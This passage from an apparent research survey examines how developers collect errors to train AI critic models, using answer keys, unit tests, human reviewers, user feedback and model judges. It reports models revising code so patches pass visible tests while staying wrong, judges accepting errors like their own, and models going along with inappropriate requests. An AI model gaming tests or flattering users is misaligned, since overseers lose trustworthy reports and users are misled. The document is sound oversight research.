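So a key that catches most flawed solutions from a mediocre model can miss most of those from a good one, because the good model gives fewer wrong answers for it to catch. The odds that the key misses a flawed solution are $q \times a/(1-a)$. As accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, $a/(1-a)$ rises from 1 to 9, so $q$ would have to fall ninefold, from 51.8% to under 6%, to keep the missed share on Omni-MATH at 34%.

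The table holds $q$ fixed as accuracy rises, but $q$ may well fall, because a better model should make fewer wrong steps of every kind, including those that leave the answer intact. In ProcessBench, $q$ is much lower on easier problems, where accuracy is also high, so 90% accuracy combined with a $q$ of 51.8% may be rare. But there are reasons to doubt that $q$ falls fast enough. The problems a model has only just become able to solve are the hardest it can do. Training that rewards only the final answer also doesn't discourage bad arguments that reach the right answer, as Zheng and colleagues point out. None of their twelve models had a notably higher process-error rate than the others, while harder problems raised the rate for all of them.

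Other models differ more. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), human judges graded the proofs behind models' correct final answers to recent competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but when only answers with a valid proof counted, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A developer therefore can't work out $q$ from the accuracy score and has to measure it for each model.

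$q$ can be far higher for problems whose answers are easier to guess than to prove. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from the Olympiad's shortlists. When the final answer was correct, the whole solution was also correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and never for three other models, including DeepSeek R1.

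Those models are all old now. More recently, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a reasoning error. So $a$ is 65% and $q$ is 15.6%, and an answer key would miss 24 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 22%.

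This is well below the Omni-MATH rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the subjects differ and Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an omitted proof as an error if the claim was plausible. Their figure is also uncertain, because physicists and AI models labelled the solutions separately and often disagreed, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 right-answer cases. If $q$ stayed at 15.6% while accuracy on such questions rose to 90%, the answer key would miss 58% of the flawed solutions.

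*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied text, directly measures something close to the missed share. Of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some, the model used remembered facts that happened to agree with the text. In others, it made a mistake and then corrected it.

Missing an error of the second kind matters more when the final answer depends on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps in long reasoning traces depend on each other and found that 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. A critic that reviews a finished answer can ignore most of those. Another 6.0% of the errors served as premises for a correct answer. These matter more because a reader who reuses the argument elsewhere will carry over a false premise. Any estimate of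 $q$ for a model that reasons at length therefore depends on how the annotators treat abandoned attempts. Yeadon and colleagues did not penalize a model for trying an approach and discarding it, but they counted any false claim it made on the way.

### Labelling steps by continuing from them

Monte Carlo step labelling uses an answer key to locate errors without human readers. It works as follows:

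1. Cut the solution off after step $t$.
2. Have a model, called the completer, continue from there several times, often eight.
3. Compare the final answer of each continuation with the key.
4. Label step $t$ right if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and wrong if none does.
5. Repeat for each step, and take the first step labelled wrong as the location of the error.

This is the "hard" version of the method. A "soft" version gives each step a score equal to the share of continuations that succeed.

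Suppose that each continuation from a given step independently has a chance $\rho$ of reaching the right answer. With $K$ continuations, the chance that the hard version labels the step wrong is

$$(1 - \rho)^K.$$

The formula doesn't depend on whether the step is true. With eight continuations, the method misses a false step 57% of the time if the completer recovers from the error one time in ten, and 94% of the time if it recovers three times in ten. It also labels a true step "wrong" 43% of the time if the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds one time in ten. Adding continuations reduces mistakes on true steps but increases them on false ones. With 64 continuations at the same one-in-ten rate, the method almost never labels the true step "wrong", but it also almost never catches the false one.

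So this detector misses errors from which the completer readily recovers, including slips that it notices and fixes, and false claims that the rest of the solution doesn't need. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. The method located errors too early mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. With a more capable completer, it located errors too late mainly on problems that the completer usually solved, because the completer could recover until several errors had accumulated.

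The labels match human judgement rather poorly. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked hard labels against human step labels. They used seven models to write the continuations, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%. The problem is worse for models that reason at length and correct themselves. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,000 solutions from such models with two completers. The completers gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and agreed less on longer solutions. Whether a step is right can't depend on which model continues from it, so at least one completer was wrong about each of the other 21%. A process reward model trained on these labels learns from both kinds of mistake.

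The computation needed for labeling narrows the collection further. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 hours of GPU time to label nearly a million steps, or roughly 80 seconds a step. To save computation, Ding and colleagues ran the procedure only on solutions with wrong final answers. When the model usually solved a problem, they assumed that its right-answer solutions were correct without checking them. They found that such solutions contain few hidden errors, which fits the 3.5% rate on GSM8K. But their rule also drops the problems that the model seldom solves, where a right answer is most likely to rest on a bad argument.

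### Code that passes its tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result against an expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems reported in open-source projects, applies this method to whole repositories. A model reads a problem report and writes a patch. A grader then runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, along with other tests that should keep passing. Patches that fail any of these tests can go into an error set.

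Tests can't detect a fault in behaviour that no test exercises. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test may also execute a faulty statement without checking the result that the fault changes. A grader that runs only selected tests misses breakage elsewhere in the project. Tests also almost never measure whether another programmer could understand and maintain the code.

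METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how many problems tests can leave for people to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-screened tasks. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

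METR needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a failed test, and some rejections reflect differences in taste. For each rejection, the maintainers recorded whether the patch failed to fix the problem, broke other code or was poor code. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more passing patches that didn't properly fix the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and drew only complaints about code quality. A critic trained on test failures would have seen few of those complaints, even though they made up a growing share of the remaining problems.

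*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) looked only for wrong behaviour. As Wu and colleagues report, it covered 877 patches from three systems that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Running all the developers' tests, instead of the selected ones, showed that 68 patches were wrong. The researchers then generated inputs to flag patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. This flagged 260 patches, including 215 that had passed the full set of tests. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51.

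This gives an estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as errors. Counting all of them would raise it to about 31%, so the estimate depends more on the undecided patches than on the decided ones. The undecided patches also show why better detectors can't simply replace judgement here, since a difference in behaviour is an error only if the original request rules it out.

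Tests become even less useful when the model can see them while it works. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which models wrote patches and then revised them against automatically generated tests. Revision raised the number of patches that passed these tests from 229 to 251 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 176 to 198 for GPT-4o. But the number of passing patches that failed a hidden set of tests also rose, from 50 to 64 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 58 to 71 for GPT-4o. Some revisions thus turned errors that the visible tests caught into errors that they missed.

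Older repair programs, which search through many possible edits until one passes the tests, are an extreme case. Researchers labelled 1,988 test-passing patches from one such program, PraPR, and judged only 83 correct. That rate doesn't carry over to current coding agents, but it shows that most passing patches can be wrong when a system searches for edits that pass.

Critic developers treat test results as the correct verdict. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a critic on coding-agent records drawn from a collection of 258,000. During reinforcement learning, the critic received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise. This reward penalised the critic for correctly rejecting any faulty patch that passed the tests.

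### When the key or the test is wrong

The opposite failure puts correct work into the error set. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, while experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected patches that worked.

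Other tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too lax. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. The reviews covered only tasks flagged by the filter, which found them partly by looking at how models had failed. The audit may therefore have undercounted lax tests, because a test that wrongly passes bad patches produces no suspicious failures.

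Screening seems to reduce the number of over-strict tests. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, though the sample was small and not random. Adding tests to catch more errors can bring the problem back. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that wrote additional tests for all 500 Verified tasks. On 53 of them, the new tests required quirks of the developers' own fix. After the project revised or removed these tests, the stronger tests still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Sometimes the grading software is at fault instead. In another audit, repairs to the program that reads the test logs alone changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches on Verified.

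Answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. They dropped other questions that had more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles, and the key used ten million, but one million is equally standard.

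Mistakes in an answer key do more damage as models improve. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong, but the key still flags every wrong solution. If a model is right half the time, about 5% of the collected "errors" are correct solutions. If it is right 90% of the time, that share rises to 31%, because the model makes fewer genuine errors while the key still has the same mistakes. Real keys also miss some genuine errors, and the share they miss grows as models improve.

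An explanation can make a false error look real. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models sound solutions together with a wrong answer that the prompt called "known correct". The models flagged 58 percentage points more of these solutions as flawed than when they were given the true answer. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the supposed mistake at a step inside the argument, even though the argument was sound. If an answer key is wrong, a developer who uses it to find errors and has a model explain them could end up with a detailed critique of a correct derivation.

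## Collecting errors that human reviewers notice

Human reviewers can object to anything in an output, including bad arguments and poor code that answer keys and tests miss. But their attention, time and knowledge are limited, and the limits depend on the type of reviewer. Paid raters see a question and an answer, sometimes on a subject they don't know well. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) notes that they typically spend several minutes comparing two answers. Expert annotators know the subject and usually get more time, but they cost more, so they read fewer outputs. Users know what they wanted and may find out whether the answer works, for instance by running the code, but they aren't paid to check it or to write down what is wrong with it.

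A reviewer has to explain an error as well as notice it, since a low score doesn't show where the fault lies. Let $v(x)$ be the chance that a reviewer reads an output containing an error of kind $x$, $n(x)$ the chance that this reader notices the error, and $d(x)$ the chance that the reader then describes it well enough for training. The detection probability is

$$e(x) = v(x)\,n(x)\,d(x).$$

Suppose reviewers read everything and notice 90% of crashes but only 40% of contradictions between distant passages. If they can explain 95% of the crashes they notice and half of the contradictions they notice, the detection probability is 0.86 for crashes and 0.20 for contradictions. Reviewers are a little over twice as likely to notice a crash as a contradiction, but the dataset overrepresents crashes relative to contradictions more than fourfold.

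Errors in one place are easier to describe than errors spread across an answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, lists as a limitation that the work covered only errors that can be pointed out in one place, although real mistakes can be spread across an answer. If a reviewer finds an argument evasive but can't say why, such a dataset will not include the problem.

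### CriticGPT

The CriticGPT study used two sets of known bugs. The first, "Human Detected Bugs", came from the ordinary rating work behind ChatGPT. It consisted of coding answers that the original rater had scored low while pointing out a clear issue. McAleese and colleagues also chose cases where the rater had described the bug well, so the set leaves out bugs that raters missed or explained poorly.

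For the second set, "Human Inserted Bugs", contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

As the first section reported, the detected bugs were easier for people to catch and less severe. McAleese and colleagues explain that a person had already caught them once. The inserted bugs were instead selected for difficulty, since contractors were supposed to keep the ones that a critic could miss. Natural bugs as a whole are probably harder to catch than the detected ones, but the study can't show by how much.

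Most of the critic's training data came from inserted bugs. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same altered code, including their own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique found it. With an unaltered answer, the contractor may be unable to check an obscure complaint or may overlook a serious problem that every critique missed. Many unaltered answers also have no serious problem.

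Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. So more time alone may not be enough. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. On the detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

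The choice of training errors affected which errors the critic reported. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and McAleese and colleagues say it learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Its critiques of detected bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers think this was because CriticGPT made fewer but more accurate complaints and had less training compute. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a more similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the detected bugs.

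Generating 28 candidate critiques per answer and favouring those that commented on more passages could recover some of the lost coverage, but it also produced more false complaints. Training on inserted bugs helped the critic find natural ones, but also steered it towards the kinds of bug that contractors tended to insert. A critic trained on detected bugs might likewise learn to omit bugs that raters seldom notice, but the study didn't test this.

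McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques for unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The researchers suspect that low agreement between raters produced a worse reward model. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came straight from ChatGPT's low-rated answers, and agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug.

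This result doesn't show that natural errors make poor training data, because the unaltered code came without a confirmed description of any bug, and much of it may have had no serious bug. A fairer test would compare inserted bugs with natural ones that somebody had found, confirmed and described equally well. That would separate the effect of natural errors from the effect of noisy ratings, though it would still leave out the natural bugs that nobody found.

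In another experiment, contractors saw two model-written solutions to a competition programming problem and had 20 minutes to say which one passed the tests, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues had to sample many solutions to find pairs this difficult, but the failures are still natural errors that a test detects easily and people often miss. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rejected poor code that had passed its tests.

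### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also used the critic to look for errors that raters had missed. They ran it on a large subset of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

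These figures describe different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 24% is a share of the answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If the critic has any skill, a larger share of the flagged answers are bad, and reviewers would mark more of them down even without reading the critiques. If unaided reviewers would have marked down 20% of the flagged answers, for example, the critiques would have added only four percentage points to the difference, and the critic's choice of answers would explain the other 14.

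The number of errors found also depends on how many answers the critic flags. Second raters who reread 1,000 "flawless" answers would mark down about 60. If the critic flagged 100 of these, reviewers would confirm 24 problems while reading a tenth as many answers. At that rate, the critic would have to flag 250 answers for reviewers to confirm 60 problems. To measure what the critiques themselves add, a team could give the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers and show the critiques to only one.

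Some confirmed problems may also be false, even when experts do the confirming. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic invented. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect among professional translators reviewing existing error marks on machine translations. The researchers added false marks at random places where none of three earlier annotators had seen an error. On average, the translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones. One translator left 79% unchanged.

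### How much unaided readers miss

In an earlier OpenAI study, Saunders and colleagues had two labelers criticize each summary in a set. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One labeler worked alone, and the other saw eight critiques from a model. Both had unlimited time to write as many criticisms as they could.

The assisted labelers wrote about 50% more criticisms. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, while labelers working alone criticised 54%. If the assisted labelers would have criticised every summary that the unassisted ones did, then they would also have criticised 24 of the 46 summaries in every hundred that unassisted labelers passed. Most of the additional criticisms were minor, and the biggest increase was in complaints about coverage, meaning that the summary left something out. Assisted labelers also found more inaccuracies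 and serious flaws, but those increases were smaller.

Assisted labelers might have accepted bad suggestions, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The people who had written the summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (73% and 71%). Since the assisted labelers wrote more criticisms, the average number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The critiques helped, but labelers who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes people about ten minutes at most.

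The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of labelers, so Saunders and colleagues think it was unlikely to produce a criticism that no labeler would have written. This suggests that the model mostly helped with lapses, where one labeler overlooked something that another might have caught. It is much weaker evidence about blind spots that all the labelers shared.

Collecting more reviews reduces the bias toward conspicuous errors if readers miss errors independently. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least one of five readers will notice it 67% of the time. The same five will almost certainly catch a conspicuous error that each notices 80% of the time. The conspicuous error is therefore four times as likely as the subtle one to be caught by a single reader, but only about one and a half times as likely to be caught by five. If every reader lacks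 the knowledge needed to spot an error, however, even a hundred readers will miss it. Saunders and colleagues warn that labelers' judgements are an especially poor standard if labelers miss flaws systematically.

### What experts miss

Professional translators miss many errors the first time they read a translation. Riley and colleagues had translators mark the errors in news translations, mostly from 2023 machine translation systems, and then review a set of marks without knowing who had made them. Translators who reviewed their own marks added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German, and deleted only 10% to 11% of the originals. Of the errors they accepted after both readings, these translators had found roughly 75% in the first reading for Chinese–English and 69% for English–German. The true shares are probably lower, because a translator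 can miss an error twice.

Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks added even more, 59% and 55%, but they also deleted 25% and 21%. Part of that difference must come from translators having different standards. The results for translators who reviewed their own marks are better evidence that people overlook errors, since each person presumably applied much the same standard both times.

Experts also disagree more about minor errors than about major ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* found this pattern among human raters, and the passages that different raters marked overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51.

 

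*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that annotators often disagreed about whether a subtle imperfection was an error in near-perfect translations several paragraphs long. Agreement can be even lower for summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries. Their agreement had an F1 of about 0.34 when the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. A critic trained on one person's marks would learn from quite different errors than a critic trained on the other's.

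Collecting errors through human reviewers probably gets harder as models improve. OpenAI says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for trainers to spot. Models trained on human approval may also come to make the errors that raters miss.

The errors reviewers notice depend on their background as well as their care. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a developer and subject experts examined answers from a system for scholarly questions and together identified 49 kinds of error. Both found 20 of these, the developer alone found 14, and the experts alone found 15. Either side working alone would therefore have missed about 30% of the kinds, though the shared kinds may still cover most of the individual errors. In a later round, five of the ten experts raised the problem of plausible but incorrect statements that would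 mislead a non-expert, and a non-expert rater is unlikely to record many of these.

Omissions are difficult to notice, even for specialists. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Unlike the clinician who held the consultation, a rater who sees only the finished note can't check it against a memory of what was said.

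### What users report

Users often complain, but usually not in a form a critic can learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with chatbots. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous answer, most of it negative. Some users rephrased the request, asked for missing information or just said the answer was wrong. Others explained how to correct it, and only these messages come close to the description that critic training needs.

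Developers also have to find the complaints among millions of ordinary messages. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, at this on their fully labelled conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Newer models may well do better, but any such classifier adds another stage at which errors can be lost. It will probably recognise "that's wrong" more readily than a puzzled follow-up question.

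A complaint may also reflect a preference. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to keep only feedback that would apply to every user who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

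Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the remaining complaints point to problems that models often don't fix unaided. They had a larger and a smaller model revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the complaint 70% of the time without seeing it and 89% with it, while the smaller one went from 26% to 53%. However, another model judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check of 63 cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

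The measurements were more reliable when the researchers planted the errors. In that experiment, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But the same model planted the errors and gave the feedback, so the experiment shows that being told about an error helps, but doesn't show whether users would have noticed it.

Users can report only the errors they notice, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Liu and colleagues found that users even tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that the exchange will distort the user's beliefs or choices, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. A developer who collects errors from thumbs-down ratings will therefore find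 too few such failures. Treating thumbs-up ratings as a sign of quality will also train the critic to approve of them.

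## Collecting errors that other models flag

A model judge can check every output, on any subject, and describe nearly every problem it flags, whereas human reviewers leave some outputs unread and some flags unexplained. The judge may still miss errors or report errors that aren't real.

### One judge

In the simplest pipeline, one model reads a question and an answer, labels the answer right or wrong, and explains any error it finds. Flagged answers go into the error set, and the rest can serve as correct examples. The pipeline drops no answers as disputed because it has no second judgment to compare with the first. Wrong answers that the model misses are therefore labeled correct, and correct answers that it flags enter the error set with critiques of mistakes they don't contain.

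A judge model can miss a large share of errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had models of different sizes solve mathematics problems, then asked a judge without the answer key to check the answers. On grade-school problems, the judge, the small and now old GPT-4o mini, accepted 12% of the weakest solver's wrong answers. The share rose to 55% for a solver with 14 billion parameters, then levelled off. Stronger solvers made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were harder for the same judge to catch.

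A better judge accepts fewer wrong answers, but it can also reject right ones. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one solver's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so roughly a fifth of its rejections were of answers that matched the key. Some of those rejections may have caught real process errors behind right answers, so the key can't be used to count the false alarms.

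### Several judges

Developers often add judges to reduce false alarms. A typical rule keeps an error if most judges flag it, keeps an answer as correct if all of them pass it, and discards the rest as disputed. (The Qwen team's consensus filter is a relative of this rule, since it keeps a solution only when a model judge and Monte Carlo labelling agree on where the error is.)

Requiring judges to agree favours conspicuous errors, as it does with human reviewers. If five independent judges each flag 80% of conspicuous errors and 30% of subtle ones, a majority will flag 94% of the conspicuous errors but only 16% of the subtle ones. Keeping everything that at least one judge flags would catch 83% of the subtle errors, but it would also keep every false alarm any judge raises.

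Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested both rules on model-written olympiad proofs, using repeated checks by one model instead of different judges. Majority voting made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw kept improving the results as they added checks. A version that also examined the proof in smaller and smaller pieces raised GPT-5-mini's recall on flawed proofs from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%.

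That fall was partly due to errors in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where a model had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as fully correct. For GPT-5, 18 of 20 rejections pointed to a real flaw, and half of those flaws were critical. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. So with a strong model, one dissenting check can be more informative than the majority, and a pipeline that discards split cases loses some of the most useful errors it finds.

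### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The calculation with five judges assumed that models err independently, but they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

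A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

More recent judges show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second would repeat, and so fail to flag, about 60% of the first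 one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

A common way to summarise such figures is the effective number of judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The three frontier judges amount to 1.4 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.2 for nine slightly older models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

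In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tried a judge with a different design, the classifier Jev, which returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% that would occur if the verdicts were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected Jev to err in different places from language models. Because of this overlap, passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained little accuracy.

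These correlations probably overstate the judges' shared blind spots, because all the studies count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with a label. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make genuine, independent mistakes 4% of the time. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.45 even though they share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise had little effect on their results for ten weaker models, but those models disagreed with the labels on 37% of pairs, so a few wrong labels could hardly matter. Label noise could matter a great deal for judges that are right 92% of the time. It can't explain all of the correlation, though, because Kim and colleagues found high agreement even among models that often got the questions wrong.

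Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone reached 93.3%. A detector has to be accurate as well as different from the others, and it is easier to find weaker models than accurate ones that differ.

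### Showing the detector a reference solution

A detector can also differ from the critic by having more information. SCRIT, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trains a model on critiques that the same model wrote with a correct solution in view. Without one, it tended to approve wrong solutions step by step. The pipeline works as follows:

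1. Seven models each solve 452,000 mathematics problems, and an answer check sorts the solutions into right and wrong.
2. Problems stay in only if they have at least one solution of each kind.
3. The critic model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads a right solution as reference, then goes through another solution step by step, stops at the first error and writes a correction.
4. The same model, now without the reference, checks the correction. The critique stays in only if the model finds nothing wrong with the correction.
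5. Training uses the problem, the solution and the critique, but leaves out the reference.

The second step removes every problem that all seven models failed, since no right solution exists to serve as a reference. The fourth step removes about half of what is left, but unevenly. It kept 91.8% of the grade-school items, 27.1% of the olympiad items, and 15.5% of the items where the seven models had given seven different answers. A critique on a hard problem can fail the fourth step's check because the critique is bad or because the model can't follow a good correction, and the pipeline treats both cases alike. The check also relies on the unaided model, whose tendency to approve bad work was the reason for using references.

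Still, dropping hard items may be reasonable. In experiments with only 10,000 training examples, Tang and colleagues got better error identification from easier problems than from harder ones (an F1 of 42.3 against 38.1), probably because the critiques of easier problems were more accurate. With the full data, F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on solutions with human-labelled errors. The share of deliberately incorrect solutions that the critic judged and corrected successfully rose from 39.7% to 50.0%, but the share for the model's own solutions rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

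*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, Mirror-Critique, with a stricter link to the answer key. A small model is given the true solution and writes a step-by-step analysis of another solution, without mentioning that it has seen the true one. The analysis ends with "True" or "False", and the pipeline keeps it only if that verdict matches the answer key. The true solution gives the model enough information to find a bad argument behind a right answer, but if the model then answers "False", the pipeline discards the critique. A matching verdict also doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. Tang and colleagues saw critiques that approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference.

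Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, show that a critic can learn from a detector with more information even on problems the critic can't solve. They had one copy of Qwen3-8B judge solutions with the reference and trained another copy to match that feedback without seeing the reference. When the trained critic guided repeated revisions, final accuracy on hard mathematics problems was roughly double that with an untrained critic, and on the hardest science problems it rose from 2.1% to 21.0%. The critic had to learn from its own attempts at feedback. Fine-tuning it on the informed copy's critiques, which is how SCRIT uses such critiques, produced no gain in these experiments.

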